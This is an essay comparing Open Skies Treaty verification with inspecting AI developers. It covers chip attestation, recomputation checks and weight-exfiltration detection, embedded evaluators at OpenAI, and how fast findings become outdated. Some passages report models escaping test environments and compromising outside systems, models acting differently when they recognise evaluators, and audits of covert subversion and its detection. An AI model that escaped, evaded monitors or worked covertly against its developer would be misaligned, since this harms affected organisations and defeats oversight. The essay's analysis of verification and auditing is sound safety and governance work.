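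But manufacturers kept the cost down partly by giving up protection against physical attack. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to the properties of large models, explicitly excludes attacks such as swapping one chip for another. This may be acceptable for a bank that rents computing from a cloud company, but it's a serious weakness when the party being inspected owns the data center. Security researchers with physical access to machines have already extracted signing keys and used them to make unprotected work pass the check. Both sides must also trust the manufacturer, which is usually American, so China has obvious reasons not to.

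Even an unbreakable chip's signature would cover only the work done on that chip. A developer could send its public traffic through attested machines and give its own staff an untested model elsewhere, and every signature would still be genuine. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, which a developer can change without touching the weights. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) deals with this by including the standing instructions in the signed statement. An inspection agreement should require the statement to cover those instructions and the filters and tools that surround the model.

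### Recomputing a sample of the work

An inspector who doesn't trust the developer's chips can repeat some of the work on another machine. The developer records each question and answer, the inspector picks a few at random, and a trusted computer checks whether the declared model would have produced those answers.

The difficulty is that computers produce slightly different results even when no one is cheating. Chips round their arithmetic differently depending on the hardware and how many requests they are handling, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. In one experiment, a model given the same question 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even with randomness turned off.

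Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way around this. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, the software adds some random noise, and the token with the highest total wins. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the inspector has the weights and the seed, the trusted computer can generate the same noise and compare its own choice with the recorded one:

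Gap = (score of its choice + T × noise) − (score of recorded token + T × noise)

Each token has its own noise, and T sets how much the noise counts. If the two tokens match, the gap is zero. If the trusted computer's choice totals 9.31 and the recorded token totals 9.30, rounding could easily explain the gap. A gap of 3 suggests that a different model or a faulty program produced the answer.

Over 98% of tokens matched when the developer had followed the declared procedure. The researchers then altered the procedure in several ways. The method could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. It worked less well when the two sides used different chips, and on the largest model it sometimes missed the smallest changes.

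The same check also makes the weights harder to steal. Someone who controls a server could hide pieces of the model in its ordinary answers, but this changes which tokens appear. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a thief could get a one-terabyte model out of a busy server in about a day. If the thief had to stay within the differences the check allows, it would take more than 200 days, and by then the model might not be worth stealing.

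The less often the developer cheats, the more answers the inspector has to recompute. If an undeclared model writes 1% of the answers, checking 100 at random gives a 63% chance of catching it, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance, assuming that a single answer is enough to expose it. A developer that altered how its model handled one rare subject would be much harder to catch, because nearly all the recorded answers would still match.

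Recomputation also brings back the problem of who holds the weights, since the trusted computer needs a copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a data centre that all parties consider secure, but admit this would be hard to achieve. Mathematical proofs could in principle replace the trusted computer, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model, after 23 days of preparation.

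A developer could also leave answers it wanted to hide out of the records, and the sample would then miss them. The inspector therefore needs independent evidence of what passed through the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that fingerprints and timestamps all traffic in and out. If the inspector later asks about a particular moment, the developer must produce declared work that matches the stored fingerprint. The design is still schematic, and it doesn't try to find undeclared data centres.

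Some of this equipment is now under construction. Amodo describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines traffic monitoring with the recomputation method on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. Those results matter more than the demonstrations so far, because Karvonen and colleagues mostly tested for faults and shortcuts, whereas a rival government would try to cheat.

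### Why inspectors can count chips but not models

Most arms limits depend on counting, but if an agreement allowed ten copies of a model, inspectors could find all ten and still miss an eleventh on a drive in somebody's desk. Watching copies being destroyed doesn't solve this problem. Two governments can watch a missile being crushed and agree that there is one fewer, but deleting a file in front of inspectors shows only that one copy is gone, and its owner can make as many more as they want from a single hidden copy.

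Chips are much more like tanks than models are, because nobody can duplicate a chip by copying a file. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a model can't run without hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore consider chips easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Counting chips also limits how many copies of a large model can run at once, although not how many exist.

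Inspectors can count chips without any new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding security cameras to make sure declared chips stay where they are. They would rather track chips than look for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so a building that looks too small to matter could be part of a very large project.

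Once inspectors know how many chips there are, they can work out how much computing is unaccounted for. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose recomputation and other checks account for 6.9 million of them, leaving 300,000 unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs 30 million chip-hours, that data centre would take more than eight years to complete it in secret. Inspectors can therefore leave some hours unexplained, as long as there are too few to matter.

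Baker and colleagues describe meters and other sensors that could estimate the total independently, but much of this equipment is still unbuilt or untested against determined cheating. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, though they probably could after five years of serious effort.

Chip counts are much less useful once a model exists. Modifying a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it, so 300,000 unexplained chip-hours could be enough to modify a stolen or undeclared copy many times. An agreement that counts chips can limit how quickly rivals build larger models, but its members would need whistleblowers or intelligence to find a dangerous model that somebody has already copied.

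## Who receives the findings

After an Open Skies flight, the observing and observed states both get the photographs, and every other member can ask for copies. Article IX of the treaty sets out the procedure (Government of Canada text).

The crew must keep its recordings on board until the flight ends and may not transmit them. When a roll of film or reel of tape is removed from its sensor, someone seals it in a container while both sides watch. The film must be developed within three days if the host arranges the laboratory, or within ten days of the aircraft's departure if the observing state does. In either case, the other side can send two officials to watch every step, from breaking the seal to copying the negative. Each roll carries a test strip with 21 graded exposures, which shows whether poor processing has spoiled the pictures.

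When two cameras produce two negatives, the side that did not supply the aircraft chooses which one to keep, so a state that tampered with one of its cameras could not be sure its rival would get the worse film. If there is only one negative, the observing state keeps it and the host immediately gets a copy made directly from it.

Any other member can request copies of the same quality from the observing state. The request must specify the flight, the sensor and the part of the recording. The requesting state must also notify the host, so the host learns who is studying its territory. Members may use the data only for the purposes of the treaty. Article IX provides copies only to members, but it doesn't expressly forbid them from showing the copies to anyone else.

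### What sharing did for states that rarely flew

The right to copies most helped governments with few flights of their own. The treaty allowed Portugal at most one flight a year over Russia and Belarus. But Portugal could request images from all 42 flights those two countries had to accept, without owning an aircraft or a camera.

Sharing also let governments that disagreed examine the same images. In the summer of 2014, Western politicians accused Russia of massing troops on the Ukrainian border. The Russian Foreign Ministry says that members made 19 flights over the area and that the images proved there had been no build-up. Russia had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the images could show only what was under each flight's route at the time. Still, a member that had sent no aircraft could get the images and judge for itself.

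The same rule helped an alliance more than a state on its own. The Russian ministry complained in May 2020 that NATO members could share their images of Russia with each other, while Russia had "no one to obtain these data from". NATO members did not fly over one another, so they produced no images of NATO territory for Russia to request.

Suppose ten allies each make three flights a year over an outsider, and the outsider makes three over each ally. Both sides have images from 30 flights, but each ally can see all 30 sets after making only three flights, while the outsider has to make all 30 itself. Russia's complaint was therefore fair about the cost of flying but weaker about the total amount of information, because Russia flew about as often over NATO countries as others flew over Russia and Belarus.

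"No one" was also an exaggeration, because members outside NATO could fly over NATO countries, and the treaty obliged them to give Russia copies if it asked. Ukraine's first set of flights, for example, included two over Turkey. But there were too few such flights to correct the imbalance.

### The dispute over passing images to Washington

The American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty took effect on 22 November 2020. The United States no longer had to admit Russian aircraft, but its allies still had the right to fly over Russia and could give the Americans their photographs.

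Graef recounts that ten days earlier, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had set two conditions. The remaining members would have to confirm in writing that Russia could fly over all their territory, including American bases, and promise not to give the United States data from flights over Russia. Russia then submitted a draft decision to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, on 11 December according to Graef and in November according to the Carnegie Endowment. The commission can change the rules on sharing data without amending the treaty, but any member can block the change. The members agreed to discuss the draft on 25 January.

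Russia did not wait for that meeting. On 17 December, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia could not let NATO members fly over it and make "everything available to our US partners". On 22 December, the Foreign Ministry said that Russia would start to withdraw unless the other members accepted the draft in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European states, including France and Germany, refused on 30 December but offered to continue discussions in the commission. Some other members sent similar replies, and some did not answer.

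On 15 January 2021, Russia announced that it would begin domestic procedures for leaving the Open Skies Treaty. When the treaty's commission met as planned ten days later, the head of the Russian delegation, Konstantin Gavrilov, claimed to have "clear evidence" of American pressure on allies (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*). He said Washington had demanded that they sign promises to keep sharing the data and to refuse Russian flights over American bases. The other members had already rejected such allegations.

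Russia had a good argument in principle. The treaty provides copies only to members, and a country that closes its own skies should not keep receiving photographs of its rival through its allies. If the Europeans were already following that rule, a written promise would have required little more of them.

But the Europeans had good reasons to refuse the ultimatum. It gave them ten days, over Christmas, to accept a text they had agreed to discuss in late January. The Carnegie Endowment argues that written promises would not have prevented illegal sharing, and that the images would have added little to what American satellites already showed. In its view, Moscow cared more about equal status with Washington than about security. It also blames the European governments for not taking Russia's concerns seriously, and says they may have hoped the next American president would rejoin.

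Russia could have checked its demand for flights over American bases much more easily than its demand that members not share photographs with the United States. If Germany had refused a flight, Russia would have known immediately and could have told every member, but it would probably never have found out if a German officer had given an American colleague a copy of a photograph.

AI developers would have the same problem with test results, which are just as easy to copy. A developer's investor, cloud provider or government may be outside the agreement but want to see a rival's results. The agreement should specify who may see the results and what happens to old findings when a party leaves. A developer could also give each recipient a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy would reveal who leaked it, though this wouldn't catch anyone who passed on a summary.

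### Who should see an AI evaluation

Two developers that test each other's models could keep the findings to themselves or share them more widely. The table shows the main trade-offs.

| Recipients | Candour | Security | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two developers | Staff can discuss faults without reading about them in the news | Few people can leak the findings | Low, because outsiders have only the developers' word |
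| All members of an agreement | Staff may say less, since more competitors learn of each fault | Only as good as the least careful member's | Better, because several rivals can examine the same evidence |
| A government | Staff may fear penalties | Good if officials protect secrets, but they may also use the findings for other purposes | High among people who trust that government, low among its rivals |
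| The public | Lawyers will probably check every sentence | Attackers can read the report too | Highest, if the report contains enough evidence to check |

Keeping findings private is risky because both developers may prefer silence. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits them with reporting this but notes that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Two rivals with a private agreement could learn of such incidents at each other's companies and both keep quiet.

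Publication also has drawbacks for evaluators. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to protect their test questions. If a report printed all the questions, readers could easily check it, but the evaluators would have to write a new test.

Publication also does not guarantee that evaluators will be frank. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the hope of future access can influence what they report. In his invented example, the company being assessed offers the evaluator a well-paid job, and the evaluator worries that he would lose both the job and any later invitation if his report were unflattering.

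A reciprocal agreement would reduce this pressure, because a rival with a right to return doesn't have to please its host. Estonia did not need to report favorably on Russian barracks to get another flight. But a rival may still exaggerate faults to win customers, or go easy on a competitor that will soon report on the rival's own models.

### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

Control over publication became a practical question in the autumn of 2026, when leading developers promised to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a company with access to some of its systems and staff. In September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for full editorial control and for openness about the evaluators' methods, findings and access.

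Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what independent auditors published. According to this account, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

In November, Apollo Research, which had earlier designed scheming tests with OpenAI, announced the terms of a four-month pilot at the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. Apollo will publish two reports. The first will cover whether training rewards the wrong behaviour. The second will cover evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect a model working against its developer. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

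OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This protects Apollo's conclusions better than the evidence for them, because some of that evidence may be confidential. Suppose Apollo found that a secret training method taught a model to hide its mistakes. OpenAI could not ask Apollo to drop the finding for being embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to leave out how the method worked. Readers would then have to take much of the finding on trust, though Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

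An Open Skies host has no chance to edit the findings, because the treaty's negotiators limited the cameras in advance. Apollo's staff may see far more than they can publish, so OpenAI has to protect its information after the inspection but before publication, when it already knows what they have found.

The terms are stricter about what employees say. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Requiring attestation helps prevent a junior engineer's wrong guess from being published as fact, and it makes OpenAI answerable for an attested statement that later proves false. But it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's most damaging remarks out of the report unless Apollo finds other proof.

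If OpenAI refuses to attest to a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. How much readers can learn from a refusal depends on how often the company also refuses to attest to harmless statements. Suppose one statement in ten is embarrassing, and a company refuses to attest to 90% of those. If it also refuses 10% of the harmless ones, half of its refusals will concern something embarrassing. If it refuses 50% of the harmless ones, the share falls to a sixth. A company could make its refusals almost meaningless by often refusing harmless statements. Requiring a reason for each refusal and publishing the total number would help.

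OpenAI agreed to somewhat different terms with Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control over its report, but that OpenAI can see the report in advance and ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. It will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined.

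The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see what the public can't. This would do little for a rival developer, which has no seat on the committee and might worry most about the unreleased models. A reciprocal agreement could instead send the full report to a small group that both developers choose, and let that group check whether the public version is a fair summary.

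### Why access is not evidence

A report that assessors spent four months inside a company and saw certain rooms, files and models does not by itself show that the company's models are safe, or support any other conclusion. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around a developer's safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or disprove and then report on publicly. At OpenAI, Apollo is examining four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer:

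1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each of these claims could be false, so a reader can ask whether the assessors saw enough to find out. For the third claim, if models had made ten subversion attempts during internal use, assessors who could examine a random 5% of the records would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). They could then truthfully report that they had access to internal records and found no subversion, even though the claim was false.

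Apollo Research may describe its working conditions. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the pilot. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained publicly that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports concern that the limits could prevent a definitive finding. If Apollo is right, readers will learn little about OpenAI's other models from even an excellent report, but they will at least know about the limits because Apollo can disclose them.

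A rival developer needs more than a good description of the assessment, because it did not observe the tests. An Open Skies member can have its own analysts study the film, and they may reach a different conclusion from the crew that took it. The nearest AI equivalent would be to give rivals the test transcripts, or to let them choose some of the tests for the assessors to rerun on the same checkpoint. To protect unreleased models, developers might agree to share only a random sample of the transcripts.

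### Findings that have to wait

Some findings are dangerous to publish at once. If testers discover a new jailbreak for a public model, publishing a full report immediately would let attackers use it before the developer had fixed the fault. The principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 therefore allow time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

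The delay needs a time limit, or a developer could keep a finding secret by never fixing the weakness. Open Skies has similar limits for developing film. An AI agreement could allow, for example, 45 days and make the developer justify any extension to the evaluator. Other developers should probably hear about the weakness during that time, because the same attack may work on their models.

A dangerous capability is harder to handle, since waiting may not make the details safer to share. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, its instructions will still be dangerous after the developer has added a filter. Evaluators could publish that the model has this ability and how confident they are, but show the prompts and answers only to people who need them. Rival developers could then prepare for the danger without seeing the instructions.

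Apollo Research (2023) adopted a policy it called differential publishing, under which the audience for a piece of work could range from a few people inside Apollo to the general public. Apollo said it might hold work back because criminals could exploit it, or because it could speed up AI development without making AI correspondingly safer. It chose to be cautious in unclear cases because publication is almost impossible to reverse.

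Secrecy also makes it easier for someone to change a report before it comes out. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the complete report on the day they finish it, much as the two sides seal film after a flight.

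## How inspections keep up with changing technology

The Open Skies negotiators expected their cameras to go out of date, so they made the sensors easier to change than the rest of the treaty. Every member must approve an amendment and then ratify it, which can take years. But Article X, in the text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, doesn't count new or improved sensors as amendments, and the members' commission in Vienna can approve them by consensus.

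Consensus still gives every member a veto, so a dispute unrelated to sensors can stop all of the commission's work. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) reports that a disagreement between Greece and Turkey over whether Cyprus could join the treaty paralysed the commission from January 2011 to July 2012.

Even after members approve a kind of camera, they must jointly certify each type of aircraft and its sensors, under an annex that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. The aircraft's owner gives at least 60 days' notice of the seven-day certification event. Up to 40 experts, normally no more than four from any country, examine the aircraft on the ground and study the results of a flight over a calibration target. They then write a joint report, and the aircraft may not make observation flights until they agree on it. Members that stayed away can't reject the report.

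### From film to digital cameras

The Open Skies Treaty required black and white film for its optical cameras, but by 2000 a German company was offering a large digital camera for aerial mapping. The United States was an early advocate of switching to digital. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, the American official Rose Gottemoeller said that relying on old film cameras was "no longer adequate", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

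Members' sensor experts began intensive work on digital cameras in 2006. They eventually placed the cameras in the treaty's existing video camera category, but had to replace the safeguards that came with film. Two officials can watch a sealed roll of film go into a developing tank, but someone could alter or copy a digital file without leaving a visible trace. The members agreed on a procedure for turning raw data into images, copying the images, checking the copies, erasing the raw data and confirming the erasure. Experts from both sides watch the processing.

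Russia presented the first digital camera system for Open Skies certification in 2013. A small Moscow company had built it from forty small cameras with consumer chips and lenses. Some American agencies suspected that it could collect more than film could, and the United States took eight months to sign the certification. The officials who prevailed argued that 30-centimetre resolution was the same on film or digital. Russia flew the system on its first mission in July 2014. The commission adopted five more decisions on digital cameras in March and April 2015, according to a compliance report reposted by Vessel of Interest (2016).

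The argument became much more public in February 2016, when Russia asked to put digital cameras on its long-range Tu-154. The State Department told SC Magazine that the request started a 120-day certification period. Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* quotes Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, telling Congress that digital techniques would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and infrastructure. But when a congressman asked whether the cameras threatened US nuclear forces, an Air Force general and a Navy admiral gave opposite answers, according to FAS.

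The United States approved a flight by the Russian jet on 28 June 2016, about four months after the request, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Representative Mike Rogers told RFE/RL that it was "alarming" what the administration would let Russia get away with.

Stewart was right that digital images are more useful than film, even at the same resolution. They can be in colour, and analysts can process them by computer straight away. Some digital cameras also record near-infrared light, which can expose camouflage made from cut branches. But every member could buy such cameras, and any member could request copies of Russia's images. Russia was ahead mainly because the Pentagon had been slow. The Stimson Center points out that a presidential directive required the Pentagon to budget for digital cameras in 2012, but it didn't ask companies for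 proposals until 2015. In 2019 Spitzer expected the American system to be certified in late 2020 or early 2021, but the United States left the treaty in November 2020.

Members could also reopen a question they had already settled. In September 2018, Russia presented a newer aircraft, the Tu-214, with a camera that members had already approved for two other Russian planes. Of the 23 countries at the event, only the United States refused to sign, and it gave no reason. Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, reports that the United States reversed its decision within days.

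Members of the Open Skies Treaty needed about eight years to get from serious work on digital cameras to the first digital flight. Once the rules existed, approving the cameras on another aircraft took about four months. Members still had not introduced infrared or radar sensors by June 2020, 28 years after the treaty permitted them, according to *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (Richter, 2020). Germany bought thermal cameras but could not get them certified, because the old test procedure covered a different technology and was no longer in force, and the treaty's commission had not agreed on a new one. Congress added another obstacle in 2018 by tying funding for commission decisions on infrared and radar to Russian compliance (The Moscow Times, 2018).

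### What satellites did to the flights

Members of the Open Skies Treaty changed the camera but kept the limit of 30 centimetres. The treaty's commission could have allowed sharper images without ratification, but it never did, and commercial satellites caught up. The satellite WorldView-3 sells images at 31 centimetres, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Washington Pulls out of Open Skies Treaty, Distressing Allies but Pleasing Moscow*. By January 2026, NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026) described a commercial archive that covers the whole world at up to 30 centimetres. Sharper images may follow. In 2025 Albedo launched a satellite designed for a resolution of 10 centimetres, but faults in its steering equipment kept it from reaching that resolution, according to the company's *Clarity-1* (2026).

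The Trump administration argued in 2020 that American satellites could do better than the flights. This was true for the United States, but smaller states had to consider the price. Spitzer reports that one flight can photograph 30 to 50 military sites, and that Germany paid about €50,000 to rent a Swedish aircraft for a flight, not counting its own staff. That is between €1,000 and €1,700 per site, while an urgent satellite image could cost several thousand dollars.

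Better satellites took away much of the flights' value as a source of information, but less of their value as shared evidence. A government accused on the basis of a satellite company's image can call it a fake, because the company processes its images alone and doesn't disclose its methods. It is much harder for the government to dismiss an image from a flight when its own officers were on the aircraft and watched the processing.

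An agreement between AI developers could lose value in the same way. If it covers only released models, anyone who buys access can test the same models, and that public testing will improve. The agreement's lasting advantages would be access that customers can't buy and results that both sides accept.

### How quickly AI findings go out of date

A military base changes slowly enough that a photograph taken in spring is still useful in autumn, but leading AI models are replaced sooner than that. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted the main releases of seven developers and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI released new models, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

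Inspectors need to know how often the developer they inspect releases new models. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news report from late September. The report also counted six main OpenAI models in 265 days, which is about one every 44 days.

AI evaluations have been slow relative to model releases. The 2025 evaluation exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic began in June, and its results were already dated when they came out in August. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is due to last four months. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release nearly three main models in that time.

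Suppose a finding arrives six weeks after a model's release, and the next model comes out at twelve weeks. The newest model then has no finding for its first six weeks and has one for the next six, so inspectors have a current finding half the time. In general, if d is the delay before the finding and r is the interval between releases,

Share of time with a finding on the newest model = 1 − d/r

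This holds when d is less than r. If the delay is at least as long as the interval, the share is zero, because each finding describes a model that already has a successor. The table applies a six-week delay to some real intervals.

| Interval between releases | Share of time with a current finding |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks (the example above) | 50% |
| 60 days (Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5) | 30% |
| 46 days (Anthropic's average, first half of 2026) | 9% |
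| 26 days (Anthropic's average, second half of 2026) | 0% |

To have a current finding half the time at the 26-day pace, inspectors would have to finish in 13 days.

The formula slightly underestimates the time covered by a current finding when developers release models in bursts. With two gaps of 45 days between releases, a six-week inspection delay leaves only 6 days out of 90 with a current finding. With gaps of 20 and 70 days, it leaves 28, because inspectors can catch up during the long gap. An old finding may also apply to the new model, especially if the developer changed little. But someone other than the developer has to check that, since the inspection was supposed to replace relying on the developer's word.

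Customers also switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports a six-week half-life for AI models, based on data from the cloud company Vercel. If a model's use halves every six weeks from the day of its release, a finding that arrives six weeks after release comes after half of all the use the model will ever get, and one that arrives after twelve weeks comes after three quarters of it.

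Tests also become less useful over time. Three models got perfect scores on OpenAI's hidden password test in 2025, so the test could no longer be used to compare them or measure an improvement. Test questions published online may also end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and can solve half of the rest, it scores 65%, although its real ability is 50%. The same error on a test of refusals would make a dangerous model look safe.

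Even a good method can stop working when models change. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so an evaluator who relied on reading the reasoning would now miss that recognition.

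### Models in use before their release

Measuring the delay from a model's release date understates it, because developers often have the model working internally before then. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release. Willison (2026) recounts in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that a restricted version, Claude Fable 5, came out in June. An inspector who waited for the release would have started about two months late.

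If a developer uses a model internally for eight weeks before releasing it, and inspectors report their finding six weeks after release, the finding comes 14 weeks after internal use began. If the developer starts using a new model every 12 weeks, inspectors would never have a finding on its most advanced one.

Developers' internal use of their own models also matters more now. According to Anthropic figures reported by 新智元, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude could lead on its own rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A fault in an untested internal model could therefore affect the next model before an inspector had seen either.

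### Thresholds that lose their meaning

An agreement may require developers to declare any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computing. This is attractive because inspectors can measure computing more easily than a model's ability. But Daley points out that more efficient training increases the ability a model can gain from a given amount of computing, so a run that complies with the limit could still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

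Suppose the threshold is 100 units of training because a model needs that much to acquire some dangerous skill. If better methods halve the requirement every year, 12.5 units will be enough after three years, and a developer could train a model with that skill while staying far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 12.5 would cover such models again, but it would also cover many more developers and a lot of harmless work.

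Developers can also add abilities to a finished model by giving it more computing at run time, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. This involves no new training run to declare, so lowering the training threshold would not catch it. Daley still defends training computing as a warning sign for the near term, since a large run is visible before the model is finished, but he doesn't think it can be a permanent measure of what models can do.

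If revising the threshold required consensus, any party that benefited from the old figure could block the change. Instead, the threshold could fall by an agreed percentage each year unless all parties voted to keep it. The percentage might turn out to be wrong, but no single party could stop the threshold from falling.

### Inspecting when something happens

Annual inspection quotas suit military forces that change slowly. For AI, it makes more sense for events to trigger inspections, such as a new model going into internal use, a training run passing a certain size, or a developer giving a model new tools. A developer could try to stay below the trigger by making many small changes, so the parties should measure change from the last version inspectors tested rather than from the previous version.

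Open Skies members did something similar within their ordinary quotas. Western states made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine between March and July 2014, during the Ukraine crisis. There were no regular flights in 2018, but members flew a special mission that December after a clash in the Kerch Strait, with the consent of everyone involved. The treaty also lets the OSCE's crisis bodies request extra flights if the host agrees, but Spitzer writes that members never negotiated a procedure for this.

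Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose going further for AI, with inspections that start automatically when monitors detect unusual computing activity. They reason that governments rarely demand a special inspection of a suspected violator that has a powerful ally. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make the accusation.

Nobody has tried this between rival AI powers, and false alarms could be a serious problem. If monitors checked 200 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would trigger about 104 needless inspections a year, two and a half times the number of flights Russia and Belarus had to accept. The parties could respond to a first alarm with a written question and send inspectors only if the answer didn't explain the alarm.

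### Starting before the model is finished

Inspectors could also do much of their work during training. If an evaluation takes six weeks and inspectors can do five weeks of it on earlier checkpoints, only one week of work remains after release. For a developer that releases a new model every twelve weeks, inspectors would then have a finding on the latest model 92% of the time, up from 50%. The last week is still necessary because the final stages of training can change how a model behaves.

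Checks during training matter even more if the agreement forbids certain training runs. Daley notes that discovering a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. He wants chips to produce signed records during the run, along with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious ones. The hardware for this is still at the pilot stage. The closest thing to a trial with human inspectors is Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, and Apollo and OpenAI disagree about how much of the training it covers.

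Standing access, of the kind OpenAI has given Apollo's embedded assessors, saves time because the two sides don't have to arrange contracts, accounts and security checks again for every model, though the tests themselves take just as long. If those arrangements take three weeks of a six-week delay, removing them raises the share from 50% to 75% at a twelve-week interval.

### Replacing worn-out tests

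The parties could agree to replace a fixed share of their test questions every few months. They would need to keep some old questions secret and reuse them, because otherwise a lower score might only mean that the new questions were harder. Outside experts could first test an old model on both sets, much as Open Skies members fly a new camera over a known target.

Joint technical work of this kind has succeeded before, but slowly. Daley cites the scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods later used to verify the nuclear test ban treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the chemical weapons inspection rules, which date from 1997, still largely work, but they expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Open Skies members took eight years to approve digital cameras. If a committee took that long to approve a new AI test, the models it was designed for would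 have been replaced well before then.

The parties also have to decide what happens when they can't agree on new test questions. If the old test expires, a party that fears inspection can block its replacement and leave inspectors without a test, roughly the position Germany was in with its thermal cameras. If the old test stays in force, a party whose models have learned to pass it has no reason to accept another.

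OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the problem in 2025 because each used its own tests and didn't need the other's approval. A lasting agreement could keep that freedom and set only limits, such as the subjects, the number of questions and the access allowed. Each side could then write new questions the week before an inspection, and the other couldn't veto them.

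## Rival developers or a third party as inspectors

Under Open Skies, the members' own officers carry out the inspections. Parties to an agreement can instead create a new organisation to inspect them all, as those to the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They can also give the job to an existing body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was already inspecting nuclear sites when the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it many more to check.

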